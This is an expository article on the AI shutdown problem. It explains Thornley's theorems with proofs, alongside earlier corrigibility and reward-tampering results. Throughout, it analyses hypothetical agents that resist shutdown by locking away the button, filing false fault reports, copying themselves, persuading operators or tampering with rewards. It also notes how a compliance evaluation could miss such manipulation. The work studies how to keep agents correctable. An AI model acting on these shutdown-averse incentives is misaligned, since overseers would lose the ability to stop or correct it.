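# Theorems on Why Rational Agents Would Manipulate Their Shutdown Button

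## The shutdown problem and the formal setting

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. An artificial agent here is an AI system that chooses actions to bring something about, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a language model with a web browser and a task. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues posed the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) for agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that the problem is hard for a much wider class of agents.

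Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. An agent that did nothing would leave its button alone, and a laptop shuts down when its owner holds the power key. It is hard to build a capable system that meets all the requirements at once. Competence is required because if developers can make agents accept shutdown only by making them useless, some will probably build useful agents that don't accept it.

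Shutting down on request is also different from not influencing whether the request is made. *ShutdownMod* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, measures whether they comply once a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant.

Soares and colleagues point out that without the ban on *causing* the button to be pressed, an agent that wants to be off but can't reach the button itself might do deliberate harm so that its programmers would press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) drops this ban, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably should encourage its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps it, and Thornley's theorems cover both causing and preventing the pressing.

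### Why a button is not enough

Some AI systems raise no shutdown problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which does not know that humans could shut it down and could not interfere if it did. Whether MuZero shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. Thornley is concerned with powerful agents, by which he means agents that can interfere with our ability to shut them down.

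One way to ensure that such agents shut down whenever humans want is to make them always do what humans want, but this has proved difficult so far. Even if it succeeded, an agent might keep serving what people want today after they change their minds. A shutdown button looks like a good fallback. The agent would shut down on demand if the button always worked, humans could always reach it, and the agent always responded to the signal.

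A powerful agent can make the button useless. It could disable the button, build a decoy, copy itself to another server, or talk the person in charge out of pressing it. It may also have a reason to, because most goals are easier to achieve while running than while switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The engineering question therefore becomes what an agent would have to prefer in order to leave a working button in human hands.

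### States, actions and lotteries

To make the question precise, Thornley borrows most of his framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. The framework has a set of states the environment can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. At each discrete timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action, deterministically or with some randomness. The state and the action together determine the probability of each possible state at the next timestep.

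A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, roughly one possible life of the agent. Its length is the number of timesteps before the agent shuts down. The framework leaves out the reward function that reinforcement learning models normally include, because Thornley is describing how an agent behaves after its training is over.

The agent's beliefs about which trajectories will follow a given action in a given state form a probability distribution, which Thornley calls a lottery. For example, a delivery robot at its depot might believe that taking the north road gives a 0.8 chance of a long trajectory with ten deliveries and a 0.2 chance of one in which someone presses its button after two deliveries. That distribution is the lottery for taking the north road, even if the true chance of a press is 0.5, because the lottery depends only on the robot's beliefs. A single trajectory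 also counts as a lottery that assigns it probability 1.

The agent also has preferences over lotteries, and these determine its preferences over actions. If taking the north road gives lottery X and taking the south road gives lottery Y, the agent weakly prefers the north road exactly when it weakly prefers X to Y. Thornley assumes only that the agent can be modelled *as if* it had beliefs and preferences, so it need not have an inner life. MuZero, for example, acts as if it knew that rooks are worth more than knights.

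The theorems also assume that if the agent strictly disprefers an available action to another available action, it reliably does not choose the dispreferred one. This assumption allows predictions about behaviour to be derived from theorems about preferences. It is a substantive assumption, because the theorems would not apply to a system that sometimes chose an action it dispreferred. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead defines preference as reliable choice, so that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y. The link between preference and behaviour then holds by definition, but every condition on the agent's preferences becomes a claim about its choices that someone would have to check.

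### Two ways to lack a preference

The 2024 framework takes weak preference (the agent ranks one option at least as high as another) as its basic notion and defines everything else in terms of it.

- The agent *strictly prefers* X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X. From here on, "prefers" without qualification means this.
- The agent is *indifferent* between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
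- The agent has a *preferential gap* between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

Indifference and preferential gaps are both ways of lacking a preference, and they can look identical in a single choice. The difference shows when one of the options gets slightly better. Thornley gives the example of a customer who lacks a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. Suppose the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint. If the customer was indifferent, they now prefer the mint. If they had a preferential gap, they may still lack a preference, because pistachio and mint choc chip are still too different for them to prefer either.

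Indifference therefore works like a perfectly balanced scale, which the smallest extra weight will tip. A preferential gap can absorb some changes, though not necessarily all of them. Put raisins in the mint and Thornley, for one, would take the pistachio. (The test relies on the agent's preferences being transitive, a condition defined below.)

### Three conditions on preference

This section defines three conditions that the theorems rely on heavily. Conditions specific to a single theorem are defined with that theorem.

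**Option Set Independence** is the condition that if the agent weakly prefers X to Y given some option set, it weakly prefers X to Y given every option set. An option set is the set of lotteries available to the agent in a given choice. A shopper violates this condition if she prefers a cheap camera to a mid-priced one when those are the only two options, but prefers the mid-priced one when a very expensive third camera is also available. Without the condition, we would have to specify the option set whenever we said that the agent prefers X to Y.

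**Transitivity.** If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and weakly prefers Y to Z, then it weakly prefers X to Z. The familiar violation is a cycle, where an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A more ordinary violation involves indifference. Suppose a coffee drinker dislikes sugar and can taste a difference of one gram but not half a gram. He is indifferent between one gram and half a gram, and between half a gram and none. Transitivity implies that he weakly prefers one gram to none, but he strictly prefers none. This kind of violation is more relevant here because the proofs mostly use Transitivity to combine preferences with indifferences. For example, if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, then it prefers X to Z.

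**Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. This rules out preferential gaps like that of the ice cream customer, who prefers mint choc chip to mint but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. Numerical scores cannot represent these preferences. Pistachio would need the same score as both mint and mint choc chip, so mint choc chip could not score higher than mint.

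Some philosophers and economists dispute whether rational agents must satisfy these conditions. Thorstad mentions Larry Temkin's challenge to Transitivity and Amartya Sen's to Option Set Independence, but doesn't pursue either. For the shutdown problem, this dispute matters less than whether the agents people build will satisfy the conditions, since an irrational agent that left its button alone would suit our purposes very well.

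### The 2015 result for expected utility maximisers

Formal work on the problem began with a simpler kind of agent, the expected utility maximiser, which assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In the model by Soares and colleagues, such an agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. They used the button as a small model of corrigibility and did not expect anyone to build a literal one into such systems. Corrigibility is their broader term for an agent's cooperation with attempts to correct it, which also includes repairing broken safety measures and building only successors that are themselves correctable.

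The agent's utility function has two parts. If the button stays unpressed, the agent gets its ordinary task utility. If the programmers press it, the agent gets a fixed high utility for shutting down and a lower one for continuing, so it will shut down. The remaining question is how large the shutdown utility should be compared with what the agent can get from its task.

Suppose the agent has a default action and a manipulative one. The manipulative action is worse for the task but lowers the probability of a pressing. Their Theorem 1 is that there exists a threshold such that, whenever the shutdown payoff is below it, the manipulative action has higher expected utility than the default. The proof supplies one:

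threshold = v − (p × χ) / δ

Here v is the task utility of the manipulative action if the button stays unpressed, χ is the task utility lost by taking that action instead of the default, p is the probability that the button stays unpressed under the default, and δ is how much the manipulation increases that probability. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which an action lowers task utility and raises the probability that the button is pressed. Above some threshold, the agent will take that action instead of the default.

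Some invented numbers show how the two results fit together. Let the default action be worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, with a 0.5 chance of that. Trying to prevent the pressing costs 1 unit of task utility and raises the chance to 0.9. Trying to cause it also costs 1 unit and lowers the chance to 0.1. The expected utilities are then:

| Shutdown payoff | Default | Try to prevent | Try to cause | Agent chooses |
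|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Try to prevent |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Default |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Try to cause |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the shutdown payoff lies between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulating the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The smaller this loss, the more closely the designers have to match the shutdown payoff to what the agent expects from its task. That expectation also changes. If an agent starts out balanced and then gets lucky, it has more to lose from shutdown. Soares and colleagues then examined utility indifference, a technique that keeps adjusting the payoff to restore the balance, and found that it failed in other ways.

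### Nayebi's result for reward maximisers

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a more recent impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of reward, with later rewards counting for less. He adds two actions and a set of catastrophic states to environments that the agent can only partly observe. One action switches the agent off and gives zero reward forever after. The other tampers with the reward, fixing it permanently at more than twice the highest genuine reward. Humans abhor the catastrophic states, but the agent's reward function scores them as positive. Proposition 1 is that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 paper's requirements across every environment of this kind. These are roughly the three parts of the shutdown problem, with preventing and causing a button press counted separately, plus the requirement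 that any agents the agent builds also obey shutdown commands.

Switching off is worth zero, so an agent that expects positive value from continuing will not switch itself off. Tampering with the reward is also worth more than any honest course of action. For example, if genuine rewards never exceed 1 per step, tampering fixes the reward at 3 per step, and each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, then tampering is worth 30 and honest work at most 10. One can also construct an environment where the agent can reach a large reward only by passing through a catastrophic state.

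This result is less directly about shutdown buttons than the 2015 theorems are. The off switch is the agent's own action, so the argument describes an agent that declines to turn itself off, which is not quite the same as one that stops a human from turning it off. And much of the damage comes from the tampering action, which Thornley's theorems do not use.

### What the 2024 theorems change

Both of these results assume that the agent maximises something, either expected utility or discounted reward. Thornley's theorems instead assume conditions on the agent's preferences, without assuming that it maximises expected utility, which makes it harder for a designer to avoid the problem by building another kind of agent. The Second Theorem needs only Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. An expected utility maximiser satisfies all three because it ranks lotteries by a single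 number. The theorem also applies to an agent that judges each lottery only by its worst possible trajectory, since that agent satisfies the same conditions without maximising expected utility. The First Theorem drops Completeness but adds conditions on planning and risk. The Third Theorem uses numbers for how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep, but it does not assume that the agent maximises their sum or their expected value.

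Thornley also aims for a stronger conclusion about behaviour than the 2015 theorems, which identify incentives to manipulate the button. The First Theorem gives conditions under which an agent with such an incentive will act on it.

In rough form, the three theorems are these:

- **First Theorem:** an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to cause it.
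- **Second Theorem:** an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other about the button.
- **Third Theorem:** an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept less goal achievement now in order to prevent or cause a pressing later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

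## The First Theorem: agents act on their preferences about the button

The claim that an agent will act on its preference about its shutdown button needs a proof because people often have preferences that they don't act on, and a designer might hope to build an agent that would rather keep running but still leaves its button alone. The First Theorem shows that an agent that did this in a certain kind of situation would have to violate at least one of six conditions.

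### The shutdown-influencing state

Thornley calls this kind of situation a *shutdown-influencing state*. The agent has three actions to choose from:

- **Prevent:** try to prevent the pressing of the button. The agent's probability that someone presses it anyway is f.
- **Leave:** leave the button alone, so that humans keep full control over it. The agent's probability of a press is g.
- **Cause:** try to cause the pressing of the button. The agent's probability of a press is h.

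These probabilities satisfy 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. Since g is neither 0 nor 1, the agent must be unsure whether humans will press the button if it does nothing. It may be certain that its own attempts would work, since f can be 0 and h can be 1. All three probabilities are the agent's beliefs, and the theorem is about what the agent will *try* to do, so an agent that wrongly believes it can block the button will still try to block it.

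Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at its depot while its supervisor decides whether to press the robot's shutdown button. The robot can send one radio message: a command that locks the door of the room where the button is (Prevent), its usual status signal (Leave), or a false fault report (Cause). It believes the probability that the supervisor presses the button would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

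At the next timestep there are only two possible states. In one, someone has pressed the button and the agent shuts down immediately. In the other, the button is unpressed and the agent keeps running. The agent's action affects only how likely each state is. Once the agent is in either state, the probability of each later outcome must be the same whichever action it chose.

This requirement is strict. For the robot, it means that the three radio commands take the same time and energy, and that nobody reacts later to the locked door. If the supervisor might discover the lock tomorrow and scrap the robot, the robot is not in a shutdown-influencing state. Most real attempts to interfere with a button would have some downside for the agent, and the Third Theorem deals with those cases.

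The decision tree has three branches, one for each action, and each branch splits in two:

| Action | Someone presses the button | The button stays unpressed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | probability f, then P_Prevent | probability 1 − f, then U_Prevent |
| Leave | probability g, then P_Leave | probability 1 − g, then U_Leave |
| Cause | probability h, then P_Cause | probability 1 − h, then U_Cause |

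P_Prevent is the lottery the agent predicts it will get if it chooses Prevent and someone presses the button anyway. U_Prevent is the lottery the agent predicts it will *choose* if it chooses Prevent and the button stays unpressed. The definitions differ because an agent that has shut down has no more choices to make, while a running agent may have many lotteries available. The other two rows work the same way. The P lotteries are the agent's pressed lotteries, the U lotteries are its unpressed lotteries, and each U corresponds to the P in its row.

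There are six lotteries instead of two because a trajectory includes the agent's past actions. The robot has locked the door in every trajectory in U_Prevent and in none in U_Leave. An agent could care about that difference, although one of the conditions below is that it doesn't.

Thornley calls an agent *shutdown-averse* in a shutdown-influencing state if it would deterministically choose Prevent there, and *shutdown-seeking* if it would deterministically choose Cause. These labels apply to an agent in a particular state, so a robot with a full day of deliveries ahead could be shutdown-averse in the morning and shutdown-seeking by evening, if it expected only collisions after dark.

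### Four more conditions

Two of the theorem's six conditions, Option Set Independence and Transitivity, are familiar from the previous section. The other four are new.

**Backward Induction.** For each action available now, and each state that might come next, the agent predicts which lottery it would then choose, or get without choosing. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each of its present actions gives. In a shutdown-influencing state, the results are:

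- Prevent gives f·P_Prevent + (1 − f)·U_Prevent
- Leave gives g·P_Leave + (1 − g)·U_Leave
- Cause gives h·P_Cause + (1 − h)·U_Cause

The first line describes a lottery that yields P_Prevent with probability f and U_Prevent with probability 1 − f. For example, someone violates Backward Induction if she values a gym membership as if she will go every day but predicts that she will stop in February. The condition requires the agent to think at least one timestep ahead, but the agent's predictions can be wrong. The condition also allows the agent to care about the past, since the lotteries cover whole trajectories, including what the agent has already done.

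**Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states. For example, the robot is indifferent between a trajectory in which it locked the door and one in which it sent its usual signal, if it makes ten deliveries in both, with the same timing and the same eventual shutdown.

The condition is weaker than its name suggests. The robot doesn't care about the attempt itself, only about what the attempt leads to. It may still care a great deal about whether someone presses the button. For example, it may strongly prefer ten deliveries with the button unpressed to two deliveries and a press. A designer could try to train the agent to violate this condition by making it dislike manipulating the button for its own sake, an idea covered in a later section.

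**Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** This condition carries indifference over from the parts of a lottery to the whole. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and compare these two lotteries:

- 0.1·X + 0.4·Y + 0.5·Z
- 0.3·X + 0.2·Y + 0.5·Z

We get the second lottery from the first by moving 0.2 of probability from Y to X. The agent is indifferent between X and Y, so the condition requires it to be indifferent between the two lotteries. In general, the agent is indifferent between two lotteries if we can turn one into the other just by moving probability between sublotteries it is indifferent between.

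A sublottery keeps only some of the trajectories in a lottery and scales up their probabilities to add to 1. For example, suppose a lottery gives trajectories t1, t2 and t3 probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If we keep only t1 and t2, the sublottery gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A single trajectory with probability 1 is also a sublottery.

**Better Chances.** For any lotteries X and Y, and any probabilities p and q with p greater than q, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers p·X + (1 − p)·Y to q·X + (1 − q)·Y. So someone who prefers a holiday to a toaster also prefers a 0.6 chance of the holiday (and otherwise the toaster) to a 0.4 chance of it. Conversely, if she prefers the 0.6 chance to the 0.4 chance, then she prefers the holiday to the toaster. The proof of the theorem uses only the first direction, but the second will matter when we ask what an agent does if it has no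 preference about its button.

Thorstad's restatement of the theorem uses a weaker condition, which says that if the agent *weakly* prefers X to Y, then it *weakly* prefers the lottery with more probability on X. This isn't enough to prove the theorem. An agent that judges each lottery only by its worst possible trajectory satisfies Thorstad's version, but if f is above 0 and h is below 1, every action in a shutdown-influencing state might end in a press. The agent could then be indifferent among all three actions even if it strongly preferred to stay on. We need Thornley's version because the agent will reliably choose Prevent only if it strictly prefers it.

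### The theorem

**First Theorem.** Suppose an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Backward Induction, Better Chances, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. Then in any shutdown-influencing state:

1. If the agent prefers one of its unpressed lotteries to the corresponding pressed lottery, it is shutdown-averse and reliably chooses Prevent.
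2. If the agent prefers one of its pressed lotteries to the corresponding unpressed lottery, it is shutdown-seeking and reliably chooses Cause.

The theorem requires a preference between only one U and its P. Step 2 of the proof shows that no agent satisfying the conditions can prefer both U_Prevent to P_Prevent and P_Cause to U_Cause. If an agent could have both preferences, the theorem would imply that it reliably chooses two different actions at once.

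### The proof

The proof below follows the one in Thornley's appendix, slightly rearranged. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, and X ∼ Y means that the agent is indifferent between them.

The proof relies on the rule, mentioned earlier, that if X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z. This rule follows from Transitivity. The agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X to Z. Suppose it also weakly prefers Z to X. Since it weakly prefers Y to Z, Transitivity implies that it weakly prefers Y to X, which contradicts X ≻ Y. So X ≻ Z. Similar arguments show that X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z imply X ≻ Z, and that X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z imply X ∼ Z.

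**Step 1: the agent is indifferent among its three pressed lotteries, and among its three unpressed lotteries.** Suppose the robot expects that, if the button stays unpressed, it has a 0.7 chance of making ten deliveries and a 0.3 chance of making eight. By the definition of a shutdown-influencing state, these chances are the same after Prevent, Leave and Cause. So each trajectory in U_Prevent has an equally likely counterpart in U_Leave that differs only in whether the robot locked the door.

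Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation implies that the robot is indifferent between the two ten-delivery trajectories, and between the two eight-delivery trajectories. We can turn U_Prevent into U_Leave by moving all the probability from each trajectory to the other one with the same number of deliveries, so Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries implies that the robot is indifferent between U_Prevent and U_Leave. The same reasoning applies to U_Cause and the three pressed lotteries.

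**Step 2: if the agent prefers one U to its P, it prefers every U to its P.** Suppose that U_Prevent ≻ P_Prevent. Adding the indifferences from Step 1 gives:

U_Leave ∼ U_Prevent ≻ P_Prevent ∼ P_Leave

By Transitivity, U_Leave ≻ P_Leave. We can use the same argument to get from any of the three rows to any other, and it also works if the agent prefers P to U or is indifferent between them. If the agent had a preferential gap in one row and a preference or indifference in another, the preference or indifference would carry over to the first row, contradicting the gap. So whatever relation holds between U and P in one row holds in all three.

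**Step 3: the agent ranks the actions by their probability of a press.** Suppose that U_Leave ≻ P_Leave. It would be convenient if the three actions gave different mixtures of the same two lotteries, because then Better Chances would rank them directly. They don't quite do that, because each action has its own U and P. But by Step 1 we can swap in the Leave versions without affecting the agent's preferences. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries implies:

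- f·P_Prevent + (1 − f)·U_Prevent ∼ f·P_Leave + (1 − f)·U_Leave
- h·P_Cause + (1 − h)·U_Cause ∼ h·P_Leave + (1 − h)·U_Leave

The lotteries on the right and the lottery that Leave gives all mix U_Leave and P_Leave. Since f < g < h, the one with Prevent's probabilities puts the most weight on U_Leave. By Better Chances, the agent prefers it to the other two. By transitivity, we can then swap the original lotteries back in, so the agent prefers the lottery that Prevent gives to those that Leave and Cause give.

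**Step 4: the agent chooses accordingly.** By Backward Induction, the agent treats its actions as giving these lotteries, so it prefers Prevent to both Leave and Cause. The framework assumes that an agent reliably avoids any action that it disprefers to another available action. The agent therefore avoids Leave and Cause, which leaves only Prevent and proves the first clause.

For the second clause, suppose instead that P_Leave ≻ U_Leave. By Better Chances, the agent now prefers the mixture with the most weight on P_Leave, which is the one with Cause's probability h. The rest of the argument is the same, so the agent reliably chooses Cause. Such an agent may be easy to shut down but, as Thornley points out, it would be less useful.

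Option Set Independence doesn't have a step of its own, but the proof needs it because it relies on preferences between lotteries that are not on offer. The robot at the depot can't choose between U_Leave and P_Leave. It also can't choose the lottery in Step 3 that combines Leave's trajectories with Prevent's probabilities, because no action gives that lottery. If the robot's preferences changed with the options available, a preference involving these lotteries would imply nothing about its choice among the three radio commands.

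### Why Completeness is not needed

The proof assumes that the agent has a certain preference and works out what follows. It does not assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries, so the theorem applies to agents with preferential gaps, as long as they have a preference between U and P.

As an example, take a robot that delivers parcels and letters and has no exchange rate between them. It weakly prefers one lottery to another only if the first has at least as many expected parcels and at least as many expected letters. This robot has many preferential gaps. It has one between 50 parcels with 10 letters and 40 parcels with 20 letters, for instance. Now suppose that it expects 100 parcels and 40 letters if its button stays unpressed, and 20 parcels and 10 letters if someone presses it. With pressing probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the three actions give:

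| Action | Expected parcels | Expected letters |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 92 | 37 |
| Leave | 60 | 25 |
| Cause | 28 | 13 |

Prevent is better on both counts, so the robot locks the door. A designer who hoped to avoid the First Theorem by giving an agent incomplete preferences would therefore have to put the gaps between the pressed and unpressed lotteries.

### An expected utility maximiser

The simplest illustration is an agent that maximises expected utility and doesn't care about button manipulation as such. Such an agent satisfies the conditions on preferences, provided that its preferences don't shift with the options available, and we can suppose that it also plans by Backward Induction. Let each unpressed lottery be worth 100 and each pressed lottery be worth 20, and keep the same probabilities. Then:

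- **Prevent** is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 92
- **Leave** is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60
- **Cause** is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28

The agent chooses Prevent. If we swap the values, so that the pressed lotteries are worth 100 and the unpressed ones 20, the order reverses and the agent chooses Cause.

The size of the difference between U and P doesn't matter. If the pressed lotteries are worth 99.9 instead of 20, the three actions are worth 99.99, 99.95 and 99.91. The agent barely cares whether it shuts down, but it still reliably tries to prevent shutdown. The effect on the probability can be small too. If locking the door only lowered the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.499, the agent would still prefer locking it to leaving it. In a shutdown-influencing state, the actions don't differ in any other way that could outweigh even a tiny preference.

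This fits with the model by Soares and colleagues, in which the safe range for the shutdown payoff narrows as the agent gives up less utility by manipulating the button. If it gives up none, the range shrinks to a single point, where the agent values shutting down exactly as much as carrying on. The First Theorem describes what happens on either side of that point.

### Agents with no preference between U and P

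The two clauses of the theorem cover agents that have a preference between U and P. Better Chances also covers agents that have no preference, because it works in both directions.

Suppose the agent has no preference between U_Leave and P_Leave. By Step 2, it then has no preference between any U and its P. Suppose it nevertheless preferred Prevent to Leave. By the swap in Step 3, it would prefer f·P_Leave + (1 − f)·U_Leave to g·P_Leave + (1 − g)·U_Leave. The first puts more weight on U_Leave, so by Better Chances the agent would prefer U_Leave to P_Leave, which contradicts our assumption. If it preferred Leave to Prevent, the same reasoning would imply that it prefers P_Leave to U_Leave, which our assumption also rules out. The other pairs of actions work in the same way, so the agent has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause.

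This holds whether the agent is indifferent between U and P or has a preferential gap between them. For example, a robot with a gap might value parcels and saved energy but have no exchange rate between them. It expects 100 parcels and 10 units of saved energy if the button stays unpressed, and 20 parcels and 40 units if someone presses it. Prevent then gives 92 parcels and 13 units, Leave gives 60 and 25, and Cause gives 28 and 37. Between any two of these actions, one gives more parcels and the other saves more energy, so the robot prefers neither.

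Together, the theorem and its converse cover every agent that satisfies the six conditions. An agent that prefers U to P chooses Prevent, one that prefers P to U chooses Cause, and one that has no preference between U and P has no preference among the actions. No such agent prefers Leave, the action we want, to both alternatives, because the button is more likely to be pressed under Leave than under Prevent and less likely than under Cause. An agent that wants that probability lower does better with Prevent, and one that wants it higher does better with Cause.

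So an agent with no preference about its button has no reason either to manipulate it or to leave it alone, and it might choose Prevent by chance. The 2024 paper's framework doesn't settle how an agent chooses among actions when it disprefers none of them. Elsewhere, Thornley defines lacking a preference between two options as sometimes choosing one and sometimes the other. He later extends this to larger sets of options with a condition called Maximality, under which the agent chooses at random among the options it doesn't disprefer to another. On that account, our robot will sometimes lock the door.

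Looking only at how often someone presses the button might not reveal this. If the robot chose each action a third of the time, it would interfere with its supervisor's decision two times out of three, but the average probability of a press would be (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5, the same as if the robot always left the button alone.

Thornley answers that resisting shutdown almost always uses up some resources, and that an agent with no preference about when it shuts down won't give up even a few resources to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. If so, an agent that would otherwise interfere with the button at random will reliably leave it alone when interfering uses any. This argument needs assumptions beyond those of the First Theorem, and it applies only outside shutdown-influencing states, because manipulation in those states takes no resources by definition.

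### Good behaviour also changes the probability of shutdown

When Thornley posted a version of the theorems on an online forum, one reader objected to judging an agent by its effect on the probability that the button is pressed. The reader argued that a good agent should make shutdown less likely, by doing such good work that nobody wants to switch it off. An agent that had to keep the probability constant might do strange things, such as stirring up public fear of AI to offset the goodwill it earned by being helpful, or replacing its human overseers with a random number generator that would press the button at a steadier rate. The reader thought we should instead protect the link between bad outcomes and the button being pressed.

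Thornley agreed that we don't want agents to keep the probability of shutdown constant in all situations, but replied that the theorem is only about shutdown-influencing states, where that probability is the only thing the agent can affect. A robot that earns its supervisor's approval by delivering parcels on time is not in such a state, because its actions also affect what happens to the parcels. Thornley wants an agent to have no preference among its actions in shutdown-influencing states, which is compatible with preferring good work to bad work everywhere else.

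The reply answers the objection, but it also shows how narrow the theorem's setting is. Most ways of making shutdown less likely, good or bad, also have other effects, and the First Theorem doesn't directly apply to those cases. Soares and colleagues noticed a related difficulty in 2015, using the example of an agent that takes extra care to make sure a new agent it has built is correctable. This might use up resources and also reassure the programmers, making them less likely to press the button. It therefore fits Soares and colleagues' formal description of an action that gives something up to prevent a press, even though it isn't manipulative.

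A similar worry applies even within shutdown-influencing states. Suppose the robot could lower the probability of a press to 0.3 by truthfully reporting that its brakes work, with no other effects. Most people wouldn't call this manipulation, since the decision stays with a better-informed supervisor. But the proof uses only the probabilities, not the fact that Prevent challenges human control, and it would work equally well with a fourth action. If the robot's preferences cover the honest report in the same way as the other actions, then a robot that wants to stay on prefers the honest report to its usual signal, and prefers locking the door to the honest report, because 0.1 is lower than 0.3. It distinguishes between persuading its supervisor and shutting him out only by how much each lowers the probability of a press.

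## What the First Theorem assumes about risk and planning

Under the First Theorem, a designer has two ways to build an agent that won't reliably manipulate its button in a shutdown-influencing state. The agent could have no preference between its unpressed and pressed lotteries, or it could violate one of the theorem's six conditions. Three of the conditions concern how the agent handles risk and plans ahead: Better Chances, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, and Backward Induction. Thornley doubts that an agent violating any of these would be both useful and willing to leave its button alone. But his reasons are brief, and the proof needs only a weaker version of each condition.

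### Better Chances and betweenness

Thornley thinks an agent must satisfy Better Chances to act even minimally sensibly under uncertainty. Some decision theorists disagree, because Better Chances implies that a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them.

To see why, suppose that an agent prefers X to Y. Better Chances then implies that it prefers a higher probability of X to a lower one. The agent therefore prefers X for certain to any mixture of X and Y, and prefers any such mixture to Y for certain. Decision theorists call this property *betweenness*. Betweenness in turn implies the half of Better Chances that the First Theorem uses. For example, suppose the agent prefers a holiday to a toaster. A 0.4 chance of the holiday (and otherwise the toaster) is a mixture of the toaster and a 0.6 chance of the holiday, so the agent must prefer the 0.6 chance.

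The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, for example, violates betweenness. Briggs (2015), a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, explains that she offers the theory as a rival account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose. To value a gamble, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each possible improvement, it adds the size of the improvement multiplied by a risk-adjusted probability of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might square the probabilities, so that a 0.6 chance counts as 0.36.

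Suppose that a cautious robot's unpressed lottery U gives utility 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, while its pressed lottery P is a sure 3. The robot values U at 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, so it prefers U to P. Now let the probability of a press be 0.6 if it chooses Prevent, 0.9 if it chooses Leave, and 1 if it chooses Cause. Prevent then gives it at least 3 with probability 0.84, and 10 with probability 0.24. The values are:

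- **Prevent:** 0.84² × 3 + 0.24² × 7 = 2.52
- **Leave:** 0.96² × 3 + 0.06² × 7 = 2.79
- **Cause:** 3

The robot would rather keep running, but it causes the press because squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. A 0.6 chance of 10 counts as 0.36, but the 0.24 chance that Prevent gives counts as less than 0.06. The robot therefore ranks trying to prevent the press, and perhaps failing, below either outcome on its own.

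The theorem's conclusion is false of this robot, which prefers U to P but does not choose Prevent. That doesn't help its designer, because the robot never chooses Leave either, whatever the three probabilities of a press are. If x is the probability of a press, the robot values its situation at 3.6 − 3.6x + 3x², a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at x = 0.6. Such a curve is always higher at one end of a range than anywhere in the middle, and the probability of a press under Leave is always between those of the two alternatives. By the same reasoning, Leave never beats both alternatives for any risk-weighted agent whose risk function bends upwards, as squaring does.

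The theorem's prediction also holds if the robot has enough control over the button. With Cause still certain to work, the robot chooses Prevent whenever that would bring the probability of a press below 0.2. If it is certain that Prevent would work, it expects to get U for sure, and no mixture of U and P can be worth more to it. So the exception mostly concerns agents that doubt their ability to block the button, and these are not the agents Thornley is most worried about.

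Agents that like risk behave differently. Suppose that a robot takes the square root of each probability instead of squaring it, and that P is a sure 7. It values U at about 7.75. Prevent (pressing probability 0.1) is worth 7.80, Leave (0.5) is worth 7.90 and Cause (0.9) is worth 7.59, so the robot leaves the button alone. But it does so only because the humans' probability of pressing happens to be close to the probability it likes best, 0.46. If the humans would press with probability 0.9 and the robot could lower this to 0.5, it would choose Prevent. It would leave the button alone reliably only if the probability it likes best changed with whatever the humans were going to do.

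A cautious agent also may not have to violate betweenness. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that expected utility theory forbids some reasonable attitudes to risk, but defends betweenness as a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked. Under betweenness, if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent between choosing one and flipping a coin to decide. An agent built on this view could be risk-averse and still satisfy Better Chances.

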